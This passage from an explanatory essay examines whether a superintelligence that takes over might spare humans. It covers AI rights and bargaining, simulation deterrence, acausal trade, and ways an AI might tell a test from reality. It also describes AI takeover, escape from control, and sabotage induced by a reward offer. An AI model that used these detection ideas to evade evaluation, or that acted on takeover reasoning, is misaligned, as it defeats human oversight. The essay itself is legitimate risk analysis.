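They think an AI would have to be extremely powerful to reach that point, partly because the losing side could destroy things the winner wanted. For example, people might build a system that would cripple the production of advanced computer chips if an AI attacked. Losing that production would hurt the AI more than it would hurt people. Even an unreliable off switch would help. By the earlier formula, a switch with a 5% chance of stopping the AI would let people demand up to 5% of everything, plus whatever the AI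 would lose by fighting. The switch would stop helping once the AI learned to disable it.

The rights might help an AI become that powerful, since it could spend its earnings on computers, weapons or political influence. Salib and Goldstein would forbid it to improve itself without human oversight and require it to record how it used its computing power. They would also deny it general rights to privacy and to copy itself. They argue that if these precautions fail, the rights will at worst have delayed a war that would otherwise have started immediately.

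They recognize that the delay could make the war deadlier. For example, people might have a 60% chance of winning today but only a 5% chance in ten years, after the AI had grown rich. The delay would give them ten years of peace but lower their chance of winning by 55 percentage points.

Salib and Goldstein believe that trade avoids the problem of preventive war because both sides gain from it. But both sides also gain from peace in Fearon's example, and they still fight because the AI will later be strong enough to decide how to divide the gains. Trade does give the AI more to lose from a war, but only while it needs what people produce.

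### Freedom within the law

*Consider granting AIs freedom* (Barnett, 2024) makes a similar proposal. Barnett expects that some AI agents will soon have their own goals and seek independence, by escaping or by asking for it. Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris advocate AI control, which aims to stop such AIs from getting around safety measures or gaining dangerous independence. Barnett suggests giving them the independence they ask for and bringing them into the legal system, so that they have less reason to deceive people. A paperclip maximizer of roughly human ability could then earn money and buy paperclips, whereas people might switch it off if it stole them.

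One objection is that an AI would still want more than the law allowed. If it owned a paperclip factory, for example, it could make more paperclips by evading its taxes. Barnett answers that people have conflicting goals too, and that good laws usually make crime not worth the risk. This is true, but those laws also rely on police officers and judges who mostly don't want to break them. If indifferent AIs did these jobs, any of them might take a large enough bribe.

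Companies may be a closer comparison, since they pursue profit fairly single-mindedly and still mostly obey the law, though they also lobby to change it. But the people who run companies need clean air and healthy customers, and an AI might need neither.

Barnett assumes that these AIs will arrive before any AI can take over the world by force, so his proposal mostly concerns the same period as Salib and Goldstein's. He expects that people will later matter so little to AIs that AIs will have no reason to attack them, just as hunter-gatherers today rarely stand in the way of anyone's plans. But hunter-gatherers have often lost their land to people who did not fear them and wanted the land. Barnett also hopes that people will be able to negotiate, improve themselves with technology, and benefit from AIs' wish to protect weaker agents in case the AIs become weak themselves.

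### A superintelligence that collects taxes

Thompson goes further and considers a superintelligence that people can't punish at all. It wants zinc, which people produce. In any year it can take everything, which is worth *S*, or a moderate share, which is worth *T*. If it takes everything, it gets only *s* in each later year. Thompson assumes that *S* is greater than *T* and *T* is greater than *s*. The AI values next year's zinc at a fraction *δ* of this year's. Paying for zinc is worth even less to it than *s*, so in this version it never pays.

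People are safest when there are several superintelligences, each controlling its own territory. If one takes everything, people move some of their production to a rival that takes less. The first AI therefore holds back if

*δ*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

The right side is the extra zinc it could seize this year. The left side is how much less it could take next year than this year if it seized everything now, discounted by *δ*. If *S* is 100, *T* is 40 and *s* is 10, the AI holds back when *δ* is at least two thirds. This works only if people can leave and the rival would rather take them in than agree with the first AI to rob them together.

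A single superintelligence with no rivals faces the same inequality, but now *s* is low because people who have lost everything have little reason or ability to produce more. Thompson takes this idea from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a ruler expecting to stay in power can get more by taxing people every year than by plundering them once. The superintelligence might even bind itself to a fixed tax so that people would work harder.

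Thompson accepts that this could also mean slavery. A patient slave owner would provide food, health care and education if these increased production. But this gives the AI no reason to look after people too old or ill to work, except where neglecting them would make others work less.

In Thompson's bleakest case, a superintelligence has only one chance to take from people and no stake in their future. He adapts the economist Peter Leeson's model of banditry in west central Africa shortly before colonization. People produce only what they need to live on, so there is little to steal. The AI can ignore them, which is worth *I* to it, or pay now for zinc worth *E* that they will deliver later. If it values zinc delivered later at a fraction *β* of zinc delivered now, the AI pays when *βE* ≥ *I*. For example, if the zinc is worth 10 and ignoring people is worth 8, the AI pays when *β* is at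 least 0.8.

People don't have to trust the AI to pay later, because it pays first. But the argument assumes that the AI can steal zinc and can't force people to make it. An AI that could threaten workers or their families might find that easier than paying them.

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome can happen only if people can't punish or escape the AI and the AI is impatient. He expects a superintelligence to be patient, since it would have no natural lifespan.

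### If the AI can replace people

Thompson's argument for taxation relies heavily on the assumption that *T* is greater than *s*. After seizing everything, a superintelligence could put its own machines on the land instead of waiting for impoverished people to produce a little more zinc. The value of *s* would then depend on how much the machines produced. If *S* is still 100 and *T* is 40, the AI has to be more and more patient to choose taxation as its machines improve:

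| What the AI gets each year after seizing everything, *s* | Lowest *δ* at which it taxes people instead |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.67 |
| 30 | 0.86 |
| 39 | 0.98 |
| 40 or more | none |

In the last row, the AI's patience no longer helps people. If machines produced more than people paid in tax, a patient AI might even accept large losses for a few years while it replaced people with machines.

The model also has a strange implication when people produce almost nothing of value. If *S*, *T* and *s* all shrink to a thousandth, the condition stays the same, so a patient AI still chooses to tax. This is because the model leaves out the value to the AI of the land and energy people use. Suppose these are worth 1 a year. That hardly matters when *T* is 40, but when *T* is 0.04, the AI loses 0.96 a year by taxing people instead of getting rid of them.

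Thompson briefly considers a superintelligence that needs nothing from people. He thinks it would have little reason to rob them but might harm them as a side effect of what it does, such as by polluting, and he suggests that people could pay it to stop. They would have to offer something it wanted and could not take, which is hard to find if it needs nothing they have.

### After people lose their strength

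The arguments differ in what happens when people can no longer win a war or make one costly:

| Argument | What keeps the AI from taking everything | Does it need a promise that outlasts human strength? |
|---|---|---|
| A single settlement dividing the future | The risk and cost of a war | Yes |
| Salib and Goldstein's contracts | Courts, the risk of war and the value of future trade | Yes, unless human work remains valuable |
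| Barnett's legal freedoms | People's power to enforce the law | Yes, or other AIs must enforce the law |
| Thompson's competing AIs | People's ability to move to a rival | No, if the rivals keep competing |
| Thompson's taxation | Future human output | No, until the AI can replace people |
| Thompson's trade on credit | People's ability to withhold their work | No, until the AI can force or replace them |

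Where the answer is no, the AI has a new reason for restraint each year, even if people don't know whether it is honest. But the AI has to recognize that reason, and people may not like how it treats them.

If a superintelligence would gain more from a settlement, people are in the same position as the laboratory deciding whether to release AI #1, because they must give up their strength before they can see what the AI will do once they are weak. Asking for payment in advance would help only a little. An AI could hand over medicines or money while people were still strong, but it could later take back the money and most other property, and it cannot deliver a century of safety in advance.

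## Would suspecting that it is in a simulation restrain a superintelligence?

An AI that has already defeated humanity has nothing more to fear from people. It might still refrain from harming them if it suspected that its victory was a test, and that whoever was running the test could reward or punish it.

In 2004 the philosopher Adam Elga described a human version of this problem. Dr. Evil is safe in his hideout and about to attack Earth when he learns that his enemies have made a perfect duplicate of him, in a perfect copy of the hideout. They will torture the duplicate unless it surrenders. Dr. Evil can't tell whether he is the original or the duplicate. Elga concluded, with some discomfort, that Dr. Evil should surrender.

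Three years later, Rolf Nelson aimed a similar threat at future AIs. As Turchin summarizes it, Nelson publicly promised that if people ever built a friendly AI, it would copy the rogue AI that might have arisen instead and run the copy in a simulated world. If the copy destroyed the simulated humanity, the friendly AI would turn it off. A real rogue AI could never be sure that it wasn't the copy. In Nelson's example, the rogue AI wants only to calculate a number to 400 decimal places. It could do that inside a simulation, so being turned off there would stop it from getting what it wants.

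Nelson also promised that in 2050 he would ask the friendly AI which promise he should have made in 2007, and then keep that promise as if he had made it. He called the scheme a possible last line of defense and listed ways it could go wrong.

Bostrom called the general form of this idea anthropic capture in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. An AI that thinks it may be in a simulation has to guess what the simulation's makers want, whether or not they exist, and this doesn't depend on anyone having made a promise.

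Turchin wrote his open letter partly to influence an AI's guess about whether it is in a simulation. He suggests telling AIs that people will test them in nested simulations, without saying how many. An AI that broke out of one might then still be in another, with somebody watching. He also lists coincidences that simulators might have left as hints, such as the Sun and the Moon looking the same size from Earth. These are very weak evidence, but his argument about incentives is better. A rogue AI might save only a millionth of its resources by neglecting people, whereas a friendly AI cares about people above all, so it would put far more effort into making rogue AIs unsure whether they are in a simulation.

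### Simulations run by people today

People could put an AI through a series of increasingly realistic artificial worlds, in the hope that it would mistake the real world for another test. Some current models already notice when people are testing them, and Soares expects a superintelligence to notice every time. He asks readers how they would know they had finally got out if slow, rather stupid aliens had been running a copy of their mind in one simulated world after another.

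Soares suggests several signs:

- **Computing power.** The real world contains far more of it than any simulation people could build. An AI could set itself a problem whose answer is hard to find but easy to check, such as splitting a huge number into its prime factors. If the available computers produce the right factors, somebody's computers have really done the work.
- **Origins.** The real world is the first one large enough to explain where the AI and its makers came from. An AI raised inside the video game Minecraft would find signs in English but nothing that could have produced the English language.
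- **Other people's reactions.** The AI could make some extremely clever trades on the stock market and watch how other traders responded over the next day. Its makers would find that response very hard to fake without simulating the traders.
- **Simple laws.** Artificial worlds are full of arbitrary details. Soares thinks the source code of Minecraft is probably much more complicated than the laws of physics.

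People could try to hide these differences by interfering with the AI's thoughts, for example by making it believe it had found the factors when it hadn't. But the AI could use the factors in many other calculations, where false ones would cause errors. As it grew smarter, it would also think of checks nobody had prepared for. Soares believes that anyone who understood a mind well enough to keep up this deception could build a friendly AI instead.

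This argument is convincing for a superintelligence. A weaker AI might remain uncertain whether it was in a simulation, but it could wait until it found out and then do as it liked. People would also have to verify that the deception was still working, which would require understanding the AI's thinking better than they can now.

### Simulations run by a later civilization

Soares's tests detect a simulation that is small compared with the real world. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* avoids most of them by leaving the job to a civilization that has already built a safe superintelligence and settled a large part of the universe. Matolcsi's proposal works like this:

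1. The civilization simulates many societies that are about to build advanced AI. The simulations must be good enough to fool a young AI, meaning one that is just able to take over its world but hasn't yet built far more intelligent successors. If computer simulations aren't good enough, the civilization could set aside real planets, surround them with fake stars and let life evolve there.
2. In some of these worlds an AI with unintended goals seizes power, and the simulators watch what it does.
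3. To earn the reward, the AI must stop anyone from building another dangerous AI and otherwise leave people unharmed. It must then change its own code so that it will never harm them. People must be free to live on Earth for at least a billion years, with only as much interference as it takes to keep them from wiping themselves out.
4. The AI must make this change before it becomes much smarter and before it makes any serious effort to find out whether it is in a simulation.
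5. The simulators use their own superintelligence to check that the change will last. If it will, they reveal themselves and give the AI ten planets in base reality. If the AI harms people or starts testing its world, they stop it, and the best it can hope for is a server to run on.

Matolcsi would reduce the ten-planet reward in proportion to how many people the AI killed during its takeover. He would give only two planets if it left just some people alive and free, and would add up to ten planets if it improved life on Earth in ways people approved of. This gives the AI a reason to do more than keep a few humans in a reserve.

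The fourth step is needed because the AI's uncertainty won't last. As it spreads to other galaxies, it will become more confident that its world is real, since few simulators would bother to simulate so much. Suppose it begins with a 50% chance of being in a simulation and ends with a 1% chance. Sparing people may be worthwhile at 50% but not at 1%, in which case the AI would eventually take Earth unless it had already bound itself not to.

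So the superintelligence would be restrained by a commitment it made earlier, when it was less certain. This is also a weak point, because the AI would have to keep its goals as it became more capable, and its makers failed to solve the problem of making a mind do that. Matolcsi lets the AI take as long as it needs to solve this problem. But an AI that became a superintelligence before it took over would have skipped the stage at which it is supposed to bind itself.

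Matolcsi finds it hard to imagine how a young AI could become confident that its world was real. The simulators could tamper with its senses and thoughts, and the world outside might have different laws of physics. The factoring test would expose a simulation running in a data center, but perhaps not one that used the resources of several galaxies.

The later civilization has to verify that a simulated AI has really bound itself, and it is in a much better position to do this than the homeowner with her builder. It can read all of the AI's code, run the AI as often as it likes and get help from something more intelligent. It must also be responsive, rewarding only the AIs that spare people. The AI has to predict what this civilization would do. People today don't have to predict or verify anything about the AI. If the AI's world is real, nobody is checking on it, and it spares people only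 because it can't tell that its world is real.

### How likely does a simulation have to be?

Let *p* be the AI's estimate of the chance that it is in such a simulation. By sparing people, it gains ten planets if it is simulated and gives up one if it isn't. Sparing them is worthwhile if

10*p* > 1 − *p*, or equivalently *p* > 1/11.

A chance of a little over 9% is therefore enough. This assumes that all simulators reward kindness. If only a fraction *q* of them do, and the rest don't care what happens to the simulated humans, the condition becomes

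10*pq* > 1 − *p*, or equivalently *p* > 1/(1 + 10*q*).

| Chance that the simulators reward kindness, *q* | Chance of being in a simulation must exceed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 9% |
| 50% | 17% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 1% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 99% |

A successful civilization might also decide not to give the reward, which lowers *q*. A larger reward makes up for a smaller *q*. With a reward of 1,000 planets, a *q* of 1% brings the threshold back to one in eleven.

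An offer of ten planets would be too small if sparing people slowed the AI down. At Ord's rate of three galaxies a year, a month's delay puts about 25 billion stars out of reach. Matolcsi proposes that the simulators work out how much a particular AI expected to lose and offer it considerably more. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the offer to the loss, so offering ten times the loss gives the same threshold as before.

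The simulators can raise *p* by running more simulations. Suppose that only one in a million civilizations like ours builds a safe superintelligence, and that each of those simulates a million takeovers. Then there are about as many simulated takeovers as real ones, so *p* is about 50%. The simulators could also make some of the simulated societies unusually incompetent. A real AI that had easily defeated a careless humanity might then suspect that more careful versions of humanity existed and were watching it.

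Nobody knows what probability an AI would assign to being in a simulation. Turchin thinks the chance that it is in some kind of simulation is probably above 50% and may be above 99%. Soares thinks simulations account for only a small part of the places where minds like ours exist. An AI might also refuse on principle to give up a real planet for the sake of simulators it had never seen. Matolcsi suspects that an AI with this attitude could not take over the world, but he admits that some very shrewd politicians would never act on an argument about simulations.

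### What might the simulators want?

Soares sees no particular reason to expect simulators to reward kindness to humans. They might reward an AI for pursuing its own goals well, or for filling the universe with corkscrews. He thinks people imagine kind simulators because they want things to turn out all right.

Some simulators might instead reward the AI for killing everyone, which would raise the threshold. If *r* is the chance that they would give it ten planets for doing so, the threshold becomes 1/(1 + 10(*q* − *r*)). If *q* is 10% and *r* is 9%, the AI needs to be 91% sure that it is in a simulation. If *r* is at least as large as *q*, the AI never gains by sparing people.

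Matolcsi replies that the AI can ask who would want to simulate this moment in Earth's history. The most obvious candidates are the descendants of the people who lived through it. An AI that had won instead might also run the simulation, but he thinks humans would have at least as much reason to do it. The AI could also read his essay, which he wrote partly as evidence that some people would want to carry out such a scheme. This makes *q* noticeably larger than the chance of a reward for corkscrews, which nobody has proposed. He accepts that the AI might think of so many other possible simulators that it would ignore them all.

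He also thinks, by the same reasoning, that people are probably in a simulation, yet he has found nothing that they should do differently as a result. He explains that people have no clear idea of what simulators expect of them, whereas an AI that has just seized power can guess that it is being tested on what it does next. That distinction is reasonable, but it depends on the simulators being interested in the AI.

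An AI could also use the simulators' principles to infer that it is not in a simulation. Matolcsi would never create a being that could not eventually be glad to exist. A real AI that was permanently miserable might therefore work out that no decent civilization would have simulated it, and conclude that it was free to kill everyone. He accepts this weakness because he considers such an AI unlikely and will not give up the principle.

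Other AIs might want something the simulators could not ethically provide, so he would try to negotiate a substitute. An AI that loved hunting foxes might get thirty planets stocked with robot foxes instead of ten with real ones. No compromise would be possible with some AIs, and they would have no reason to cooperate.

### Can a victorious AI fight back with its own simulations?

Lucius Bushnaq replied to Matolcsi that an AI that had taken over the universe could also run simulations, in which young AIs killed people and suffered no penalty. If the AI was much more likely than humanity to win, it could outnumber humanity's simulations using few of its resources.

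Suppose humanity has a 1% chance of winning, and whichever side wins will run a million simulations. On average, humans will run 10,000 simulations and the AI will run 990,000. A simulated AI then has a 1% chance of being in a simulation run by humans, which seems too low to restrain it.

But an AI deciding how to treat people can ignore the victorious AI's simulations if its choice makes no difference to what it gets in them. That leaves 10,000 simulations in which it would gain ten planets each, or 100,000 planets in all, against a 99% chance of giving up one planet in reality. The victorious AI could change the answer only if it rewarded its simulated copies for killing people.

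Matolcsi thinks a superintelligence would find it hard to outbid humanity in rewarding simulated copies of itself, because some people would give up many planets to save one Earth. A paperclip maximizer was also going to turn all its planets into paperclips anyway, so giving ten of them to a simulated copy would add no paperclips to the total. Humans can offer the copy paperclips that would not otherwise exist.

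Counter-simulations are more of a threat when the AI wants only to survive. Matolcsi would bargain harder with such an AI, since it has little use for an entire universe. If a simulated AI handed power to a new AI that shared human values and would protect the old one, the simulators would guarantee the old AI's survival. If it spared people but kept power, they would give it a 50% chance of survival, and if it harmed people needlessly, 25% at most. With a 10% chance of being in such a simulation, an AI would raise its overall chance of survival by at least 2.5 percentage points by sparing people, and by at least another five by handing over power.

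However, an AI that kept the universe could use it to simulate its own early life many times and let every copy live forever. Most copies would then survive whatever humans did. Matolcsi says he doesn't know whether an AI would prefer this to handing over power. He expects it to leave Earth alone either way, because it would give up very little by doing so.

### Does the number of copies matter?

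Bushnaq and Soares both doubt that the number of simulations should influence an AI that cares about the world outside the simulations. An AI that wants paperclips, for example, can choose the behavior that leads to the most paperclips overall, counting both the worlds where it wins and the worlds where humans do, without needing to work out which world it is probably in.

Suppose again that humans have a 1% chance of winning and would then hand over ten million planets in total. They could give ten planets to each of a million simulated AIs, or all ten million to a single one. Either way, the AI's expected gain from being the kind that spares people is 100,000 planets. On this view, the simulations only help humans find out what the AI would have done, and the AI's reason to spare people is the planets it could receive.

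Matolcsi agrees with this for an AI that reasons so consistently. He would still spread the reward over many simulations because the first AI to seize power might not be so consistent. Many people ignore a 1% chance of an enormous prize but would take notice if they thought they were probably being tested. The simulations would use few resources compared with the planets, so he sees little reason not to run them.

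A related objection is that the AI should act as if its world is real, because it could control a whole universe in a real world and only ten planets in a simulated one. But sparing people would only require it to give up Earth and perhaps some time, since it could still take everything else.

The objection would succeed if people asked for much more. Soares considers a plan in which the AI hands over half the universe, and people use that half to run simulations and reward the AI's copies with 1% of the universe. The AI would end up with 51% by agreeing and 100% by refusing. The reward therefore has to come from worlds where people succeeded without the AI's help, and how much people in those worlds could give is a separate question.

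### Rewards and threats

Nelson proposed turning off simulated AIs that misbehaved, and Turchin wants a friendly AI to punish them, even with what he calls a personal hell. Soares considers such plans threats, because people would spend resources to make things worse for the AI in order to change its behavior. Under logical decision theory, an AI has good reason not to give in to threats, since giving in would encourage everyone to threaten it.

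His example is an AI that cares only about keeping its reward signal at 1. If it gives in to threats, people have a reason to create many threatened copies, whose reward averages 0.5. If it never gives in, people gain nothing by making the copies, and there is probably just one AI with a reward of 1. People might punish the copies anyway, out of stubbornness, but if they would do so whatever the AI did, giving in wouldn't prevent it. Giving in to stubborn people would also lead other agents to alter their own minds to become stubborn.

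Before it looked at the outside world, an AI could commit itself to ignoring threats. Every copy of it that the simulators made would then have the same commitment. One defender of Nelson's idea replied that the commitment works only if the AI ignores threats from everyone, including people it considers irrational, and treats every simulation meant to deter it as a threat.

Matolcsi avoids most of this by offering rewards. To tell an offer from a threat, we can ask whether the AI would prefer that nobody had simulated it. A copy that gets ten planets is better off for having been simulated, and even one that harms people may be allowed to go on running on a server. A copy in Turchin's hell would have been better off if nobody had created it. The coin toss for AIs that want only to survive is closer to a threat, though a copy with a 25% chance of living on may still prefer that to never having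 been simulated.

One commenter warned that mature superintelligences might retaliate against anyone who fooled young ones. Matolcsi answered that he isn't trying to trick an AI into acting against its own interests. An AI that understood the whole scheme would still have reason to accept.

### AIs that want only reward

These arguments mostly imagine an AI that wants something in the wider universe. A reward-seeker wants a high score for what it is doing now, so ten planets might mean nothing to it. But simulators control everything in a simulation, including the score, and could simply give it a high one. In February 2026 Mallen, a researcher at Redwood Research, took up the general problem in *Will reward-seekers respond to distant incentives?*

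Such an AI probably wouldn't refuse to give in to threats on principle. Redwood Research (2026) argues that reward-seekers are likely to follow causal decision theory, because training would tend to remove any habit of giving up reward in the current task so that copies of the AI could get more in others. A causal reasoner can still respond to the possibility that it is in a simulation, because if it is, its action causes the simulators to reward it. It doesn't have to believe that its choice influences anyone it never meets.

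A reward-seeker might therefore be easier to restrain in this way than a paperclip maximizer, if it treats a score from simulators as the kind of reward it wants. But other people could make it offers too, so its uncertainty about being in a simulation, which might protect people after a takeover, could also help cause one. Somebody who wanted an AI to sabotage its developers could promise to simulate it later and reward it for sabotage. If its developers give it one unit of reward for honest work and the saboteur offers ten, it should choose sabotage once it thinks there is more than a one-in-eleven chance that it is in the saboteur's simulation.

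## Would a superintelligence spare humans as part of a bargain with distant worlds?

*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* proposes rewarding a simulated AI with ten planets for sparing people. Those planets would have to come from worlds where people kept control of AI. An acausal bargain involves the same kind of payment but no simulation. People in those worlds devote some of their resources to the goals of an AI elsewhere, and in return that AI leaves people alive in the world it has taken over.

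Both sides can gain from the bargain because a paperclip maximizer would prefer ten distant planets of paperclips to one here, and many people would give up ten planets out of billions to save an inhabited Earth. A total utilitarian, who wants the largest possible sum of welfare, might refuse because ten planets could hold more happy lives than one.

### Who could the partners be?

The closest candidates are other branches of quantum history. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, chance events at the smallest scales have every possible outcome, each in its own branch of reality. Branches have different weights, which match the probabilities physicists calculate. In some branches, people much like us may have built a safe superintelligence.

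Physicists disagree about this interpretation. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) cites tentative polls in which between 10% and 50% of them accepted it. But the bargain only needs a very large universe. If space is infinite, there are probably other civilizations too far away to reach. Some may have learned to build safe AI, and others may have lost to their own AIs, which could also be looking for partners.

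### Cooperation between similar reasoners

In the usual kind of acausal trade, each party models the other, and this may never end, as when two programs simulate each other. Oesterheld relies on similarity between the parties instead. He adapts a game from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, in which 20 people who think alike receive the same letter. Each can cooperate, which gives every other player $2, or defect, which gives the defector $5.

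A player earns $5 more by defecting, whatever the others do. But if all 20 reason alike, they will probably all make the same choice, and each gets $38 if they all cooperate and $5 if they all defect. Hofstadter called cooperating for this reason "superrationality". The similarity doesn't have to be perfect. If a player's cooperation raises the probability that each of the others cooperates by *c*, she can expect 38*c* more dollars from them, which is more than the $5 she gives up if *c* is above about 13%.

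With only two players, cooperation is worthwhile only if what each gives the other is worth more than 1/*c* times what it gives up. If each is 80% likely to do whatever the other does, one player's cooperation raises the probability that the other cooperates from 20% to 80%. That makes *c* 0.6, so the gift must be worth more than five thirds of the sacrifice. In a huge universe, weak correlations add up across many agents. If one agent's cooperation raises the probability that each of a billion others cooperates by one percentage point, it can expect ten million more cooperators.

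An AI that wants paperclips could apply this reasoning to agents it will never meet. If it serves their goals when that requires giving up little, it has evidence that similar reasoners also serve others' goals, and some of them may be well placed to make paperclips. The agents it helps don't have to be the ones who help it. Humans here would benefit if enough of these agents wanted them to live.

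Oesterheld argues that an AI gains from helping another agent only if that agent cooperates for the same kind of reason, so the AI would not consider everyone's wishes. He also thinks two AIs built on the same decision theory may be more closely correlated than two humans. An AI might therefore cooperate mainly with other AIs, which may not care whether humans live.

An agent can also lose its reason to cooperate if it learns too much about what the others will do. Oesterheld imagines a postal worker, nearly always right, who tells a player that 18 of the other 19 players will defect. The player's own choice then gives her no further evidence about theirs, so she should defect too. A superintelligence that could work out directly what distant agents do would lose its reason to cooperate in the same way.

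When Hofstadter played a similar game with 20 friends and colleagues, 14 defected, and most of those who cooperated had other reasons. Researchers now call the idea evidential cooperation in large worlds. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) did some of this research, but CLR's *Overview* says it is not currently a research priority.

### Paying after the result is known

By the time either side has to keep its part of the bargain, it knows who won. Oesterheld discusses a coin toss that raises the same difficulty. A perfect predictor tosses a coin and, if it lands tails, asks you for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives you $10,000 if it expects you would have paid on tails. Once the coin has landed tails, paying gains you nothing, but before the toss, being someone who would pay was worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100, or $4,950, on average.

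People who have survived are like the player who sees tails, since they are already safe when the time comes to give up planets. An AI that has already won is in the same position, since it could keep everything. The bargain works only if both act as they would have wanted to before they knew the result. A causal reasoner would not do this, though actual simulations might still influence it.

Soares accepts this part of the argument. He expects that some successful civilizations will look for ways their own history could have gone wrong, and offer the AIs in those histories something in return for sparing people. He doubts that they could offer enough.

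### What people can afford

Let *p* be the share of worlds, by weight, in which people win, and suppose an AI wins in the rest. People spend a share *f* of their resources on the AI's goals, and the AI gives up a share *s* of its own. If both sides control equally large universes, the AI gains when

*pf* > (1 − *p*)*s*, or equivalently *s* < *fp*/(1 − *p*).

When *p* is small, people can bargain for a share of only about *p*, even if they hand over everything they have. Bushnaq made this point in reply to Matolcsi. If Alice would win a fight over a chocolate pie with probability 1 − *p*, Bob can hope for roughly a fraction *p* of it.

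A slice of that size may still be plenty. The table uses the earlier figures for what an AI loses by delaying its expansion to keep people alive:

| Share of worlds where people win, *p* | Share of their wealth that covers a month's delay | Share that covers a year's delay, with rival civilizations |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 part in 60 billion | 1 part in 100 million |
| 10% | 1 part in 6.7 billion | 1 part in 11 million |
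| 1% | 1 part in 600 million | 1 part in 1 million |
| One in a million | 1 part in 60,000 | 1% |
| One in 10 billion | one sixth | more than everything |

If people win half the time, very few of them would have to contribute. Matolcsi calculates that if everyone now alive received an equal share of the universe, the shares of 80 people could cover the one part in 100 million.

But people can offer resources only in worlds where they have succeeded in building safe AI. Habryka therefore describes the bargain as a multiplier on success. It might let people in those worlds rescue some of the worlds that failed, but it gives nobody a reason to worry less about building safe AI, because all the resources for the bargain depend on it.

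### Seventy-five coincidences

Soares thinks *p* may be far too small for any row of the table. If people who are about to lose would have needed 75 even-odds quantum events to all go their way to win, *p* is 2⁻⁷⁵, or about 3 in 10²³. With about 2 × 10²¹ stars within reach, survivors who traded everything they had could get about a twentieth of one star in return.

He distinguishes this *p* from our own uncertainty. Someone who doesn't know the thousandth digit of pi may give each possible digit a 10% chance, but the actual digit is the same in every branch. Likewise, people might think there is a 20% chance that AI is easy to make safe and nearly every branch succeeds, and an 80% chance that it is so hard that nearly every branch fails. If an AI has taken over, the second case is almost certainly true, and there may be hardly any survivors in nearby branches to bargain with it.

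Matolcsi doubts that the outcome is so firmly settled even five years ahead. A war might destroy Taiwan's chip industry, or a president in El Salvador might legalize genetic enhancement experiments that produce better researchers. Matolcsi also argues that Soares's figure is hard to reconcile with Soares's career. Quantum chance influenced which child Soares's parents had. If all such chances together could barely change the outcome, then his life's work could barely change it either, and he might do more good by buying bed nets against malaria.

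Greenblatt estimated this by supposing that the risk of a takeover would be one in 10 billion higher if Soares had never been born. A very small amount of quantum luck about 35 years ago could produce another person as useful, so 75 coincidences should be able to change the odds by at least one in 10 billion, which is far more than 2⁻⁷⁵. Over ten years, luck could at least spare Soares a week of illness, which by the same reasoning would change the odds by about one in 10 trillion. But Greenblatt added that trade would be difficult if only one branch in 10 billion survived. That case is the row of the table in which a month's delay takes a sixth of everything.

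Soares replied that it makes sense to work on a problem whose answer is already settled if you don't know the answer. He also explained that 2⁻⁷⁵ was the point at which survivors could no longer buy a star, not an estimate for people living in 2024. He was thinking of people who can already hear the AI's factories coming. He thinks 75 coincidences would very likely be enough if history branched 50 years ago, because they could change who was born.

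### Near relatives and distant strangers

The answer depends heavily on which worlds count as partners. People in a branch that split from ours last year would care a great deal about us because they are almost the same people, but if we are doomed, nearly all of them probably are too. Branches that split off long ago may include many more survivors, but those survivors would also have many more doomed populations to save and less reason to choose ours.

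Greenblatt's optimistic figure includes help from distant civilizations. He assumes that evolved life controls 1% of all resources and would devote a millionth of that to saving others from AIs, which he considers conservative. The total is one part in 100 million of all resources, which he thinks should be enough to keep people from being killed. Soares can accept the 1%, but he expects most civilizations to devote their rescue resources to populations closer to themselves.

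Strangers might have a selfish reason to help each other if they joined an insurance pool before knowing who would need help. Suppose three planets each have an even chance of losing to an AI, and each promises to use some of its resources to save the others if it wins. If the outcomes are independent, people on a given planet die only if all three lose, so their risk falls from 50% to 12.5%. If all three win or lose together, the risk stays at 50%.

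Soares suspects the second case is closer to the truth, because the same difficulty may defeat every civilization about as capable as ours. More capable ones could see that they were safer and stay out of the pool. He compares humanity to a lifelong smoker who asks to buy cancer insurance after a tumor has appeared in his throat. Greenblatt answers that the smoker should have joined at age ten. Soares likens that arrangement to a contract that is "void if you try to read the fine print", because it asks successful civilizations to ignore what they have since learned about themselves.

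Soares also worked out what such a pool might offer. If each successful civilization contributes a millionth of its resources, one in a thousand succeeds, and the AI demands a thousandfold premium for distance and other difficulties, humanity gets one trillionth of the universe. At the rates used earlier, that would cover less than two days' delay. Without the premium it would cover several years, so the result depends heavily on a factor nobody knows how to estimate. Greenblatt thinks such schemes have perhaps a 35% chance of mattering, or 20% if Soares is right about the general level of risk. He thinks they are likely to matter only if simple kindness hasn't already achieved most of what they could.

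### Finding the right AI to pay

Survivors don't know the goals of the AIs in other worlds, which might be to make paperclips, gold obelisks or staples. One reader calculated that if it takes 100 bits to describe an AI's goals, there are about 10³⁰ possible AIs, far too many to compensate.

Survivors could instead choose at random which goal to serve. If there are a million equally likely goals, people in each successful branch could roll quantum dice to pick one. A millionth of all the resources survivors hand over would then go to paperclips, but paperclip maximizers also rule only a millionth of the lost worlds. Each kind of AI therefore gets the same return as if its goal were the only one.

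Soares raised a harder version of the problem, which is that survivors can imagine many civilizations that might have died but never existed. If there are a thousand plausible imaginary civilizations for every real one, only a thousandth of the payments go towards saving real people, and he thought the true ratio might be astronomically worse.

Matolcsi answered that the AI has to make the same guess. If survivors simulate the AIs they imagine and reward those that spare people, a real AI that can't tell whether it is simulated has the same reason to spare people. Soares conceded this, but he still thinks it may be hard to fool a superintelligence about which kind of world it is in.

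### Would the survivors pay?

Survivors might prefer to spend their planets on something else. Soares guessed that one large universe would be more than twice as much fun as two small ones, because people enjoy themselves more together. Habryka would consider recreating lost Earths inside the worlds people control, which he expects to be much easier than buying them back. Another reader suggested paying AIs only to kill people painlessly, and then simulating those people elsewhere.

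Matolcsi replies that the bargain doesn't need everyone's support. In most rows of the table, a small minority could supply the resources for it if the survivors let individuals use their own share as they wish. He admits that he may eventually become a total utilitarian, and wanted to bind his future self for that reason.

Buck Shlegeris advised him not to, and thought people should promise only to consider the argument carefully later and carry out the scheme if it still looked good. Wei Dai, who helped develop logical decision theory, doubted that anyone could make such a promise binding. A child might vow to spend any future fortune on comic books and action figures, but the adult would ignore the vow.

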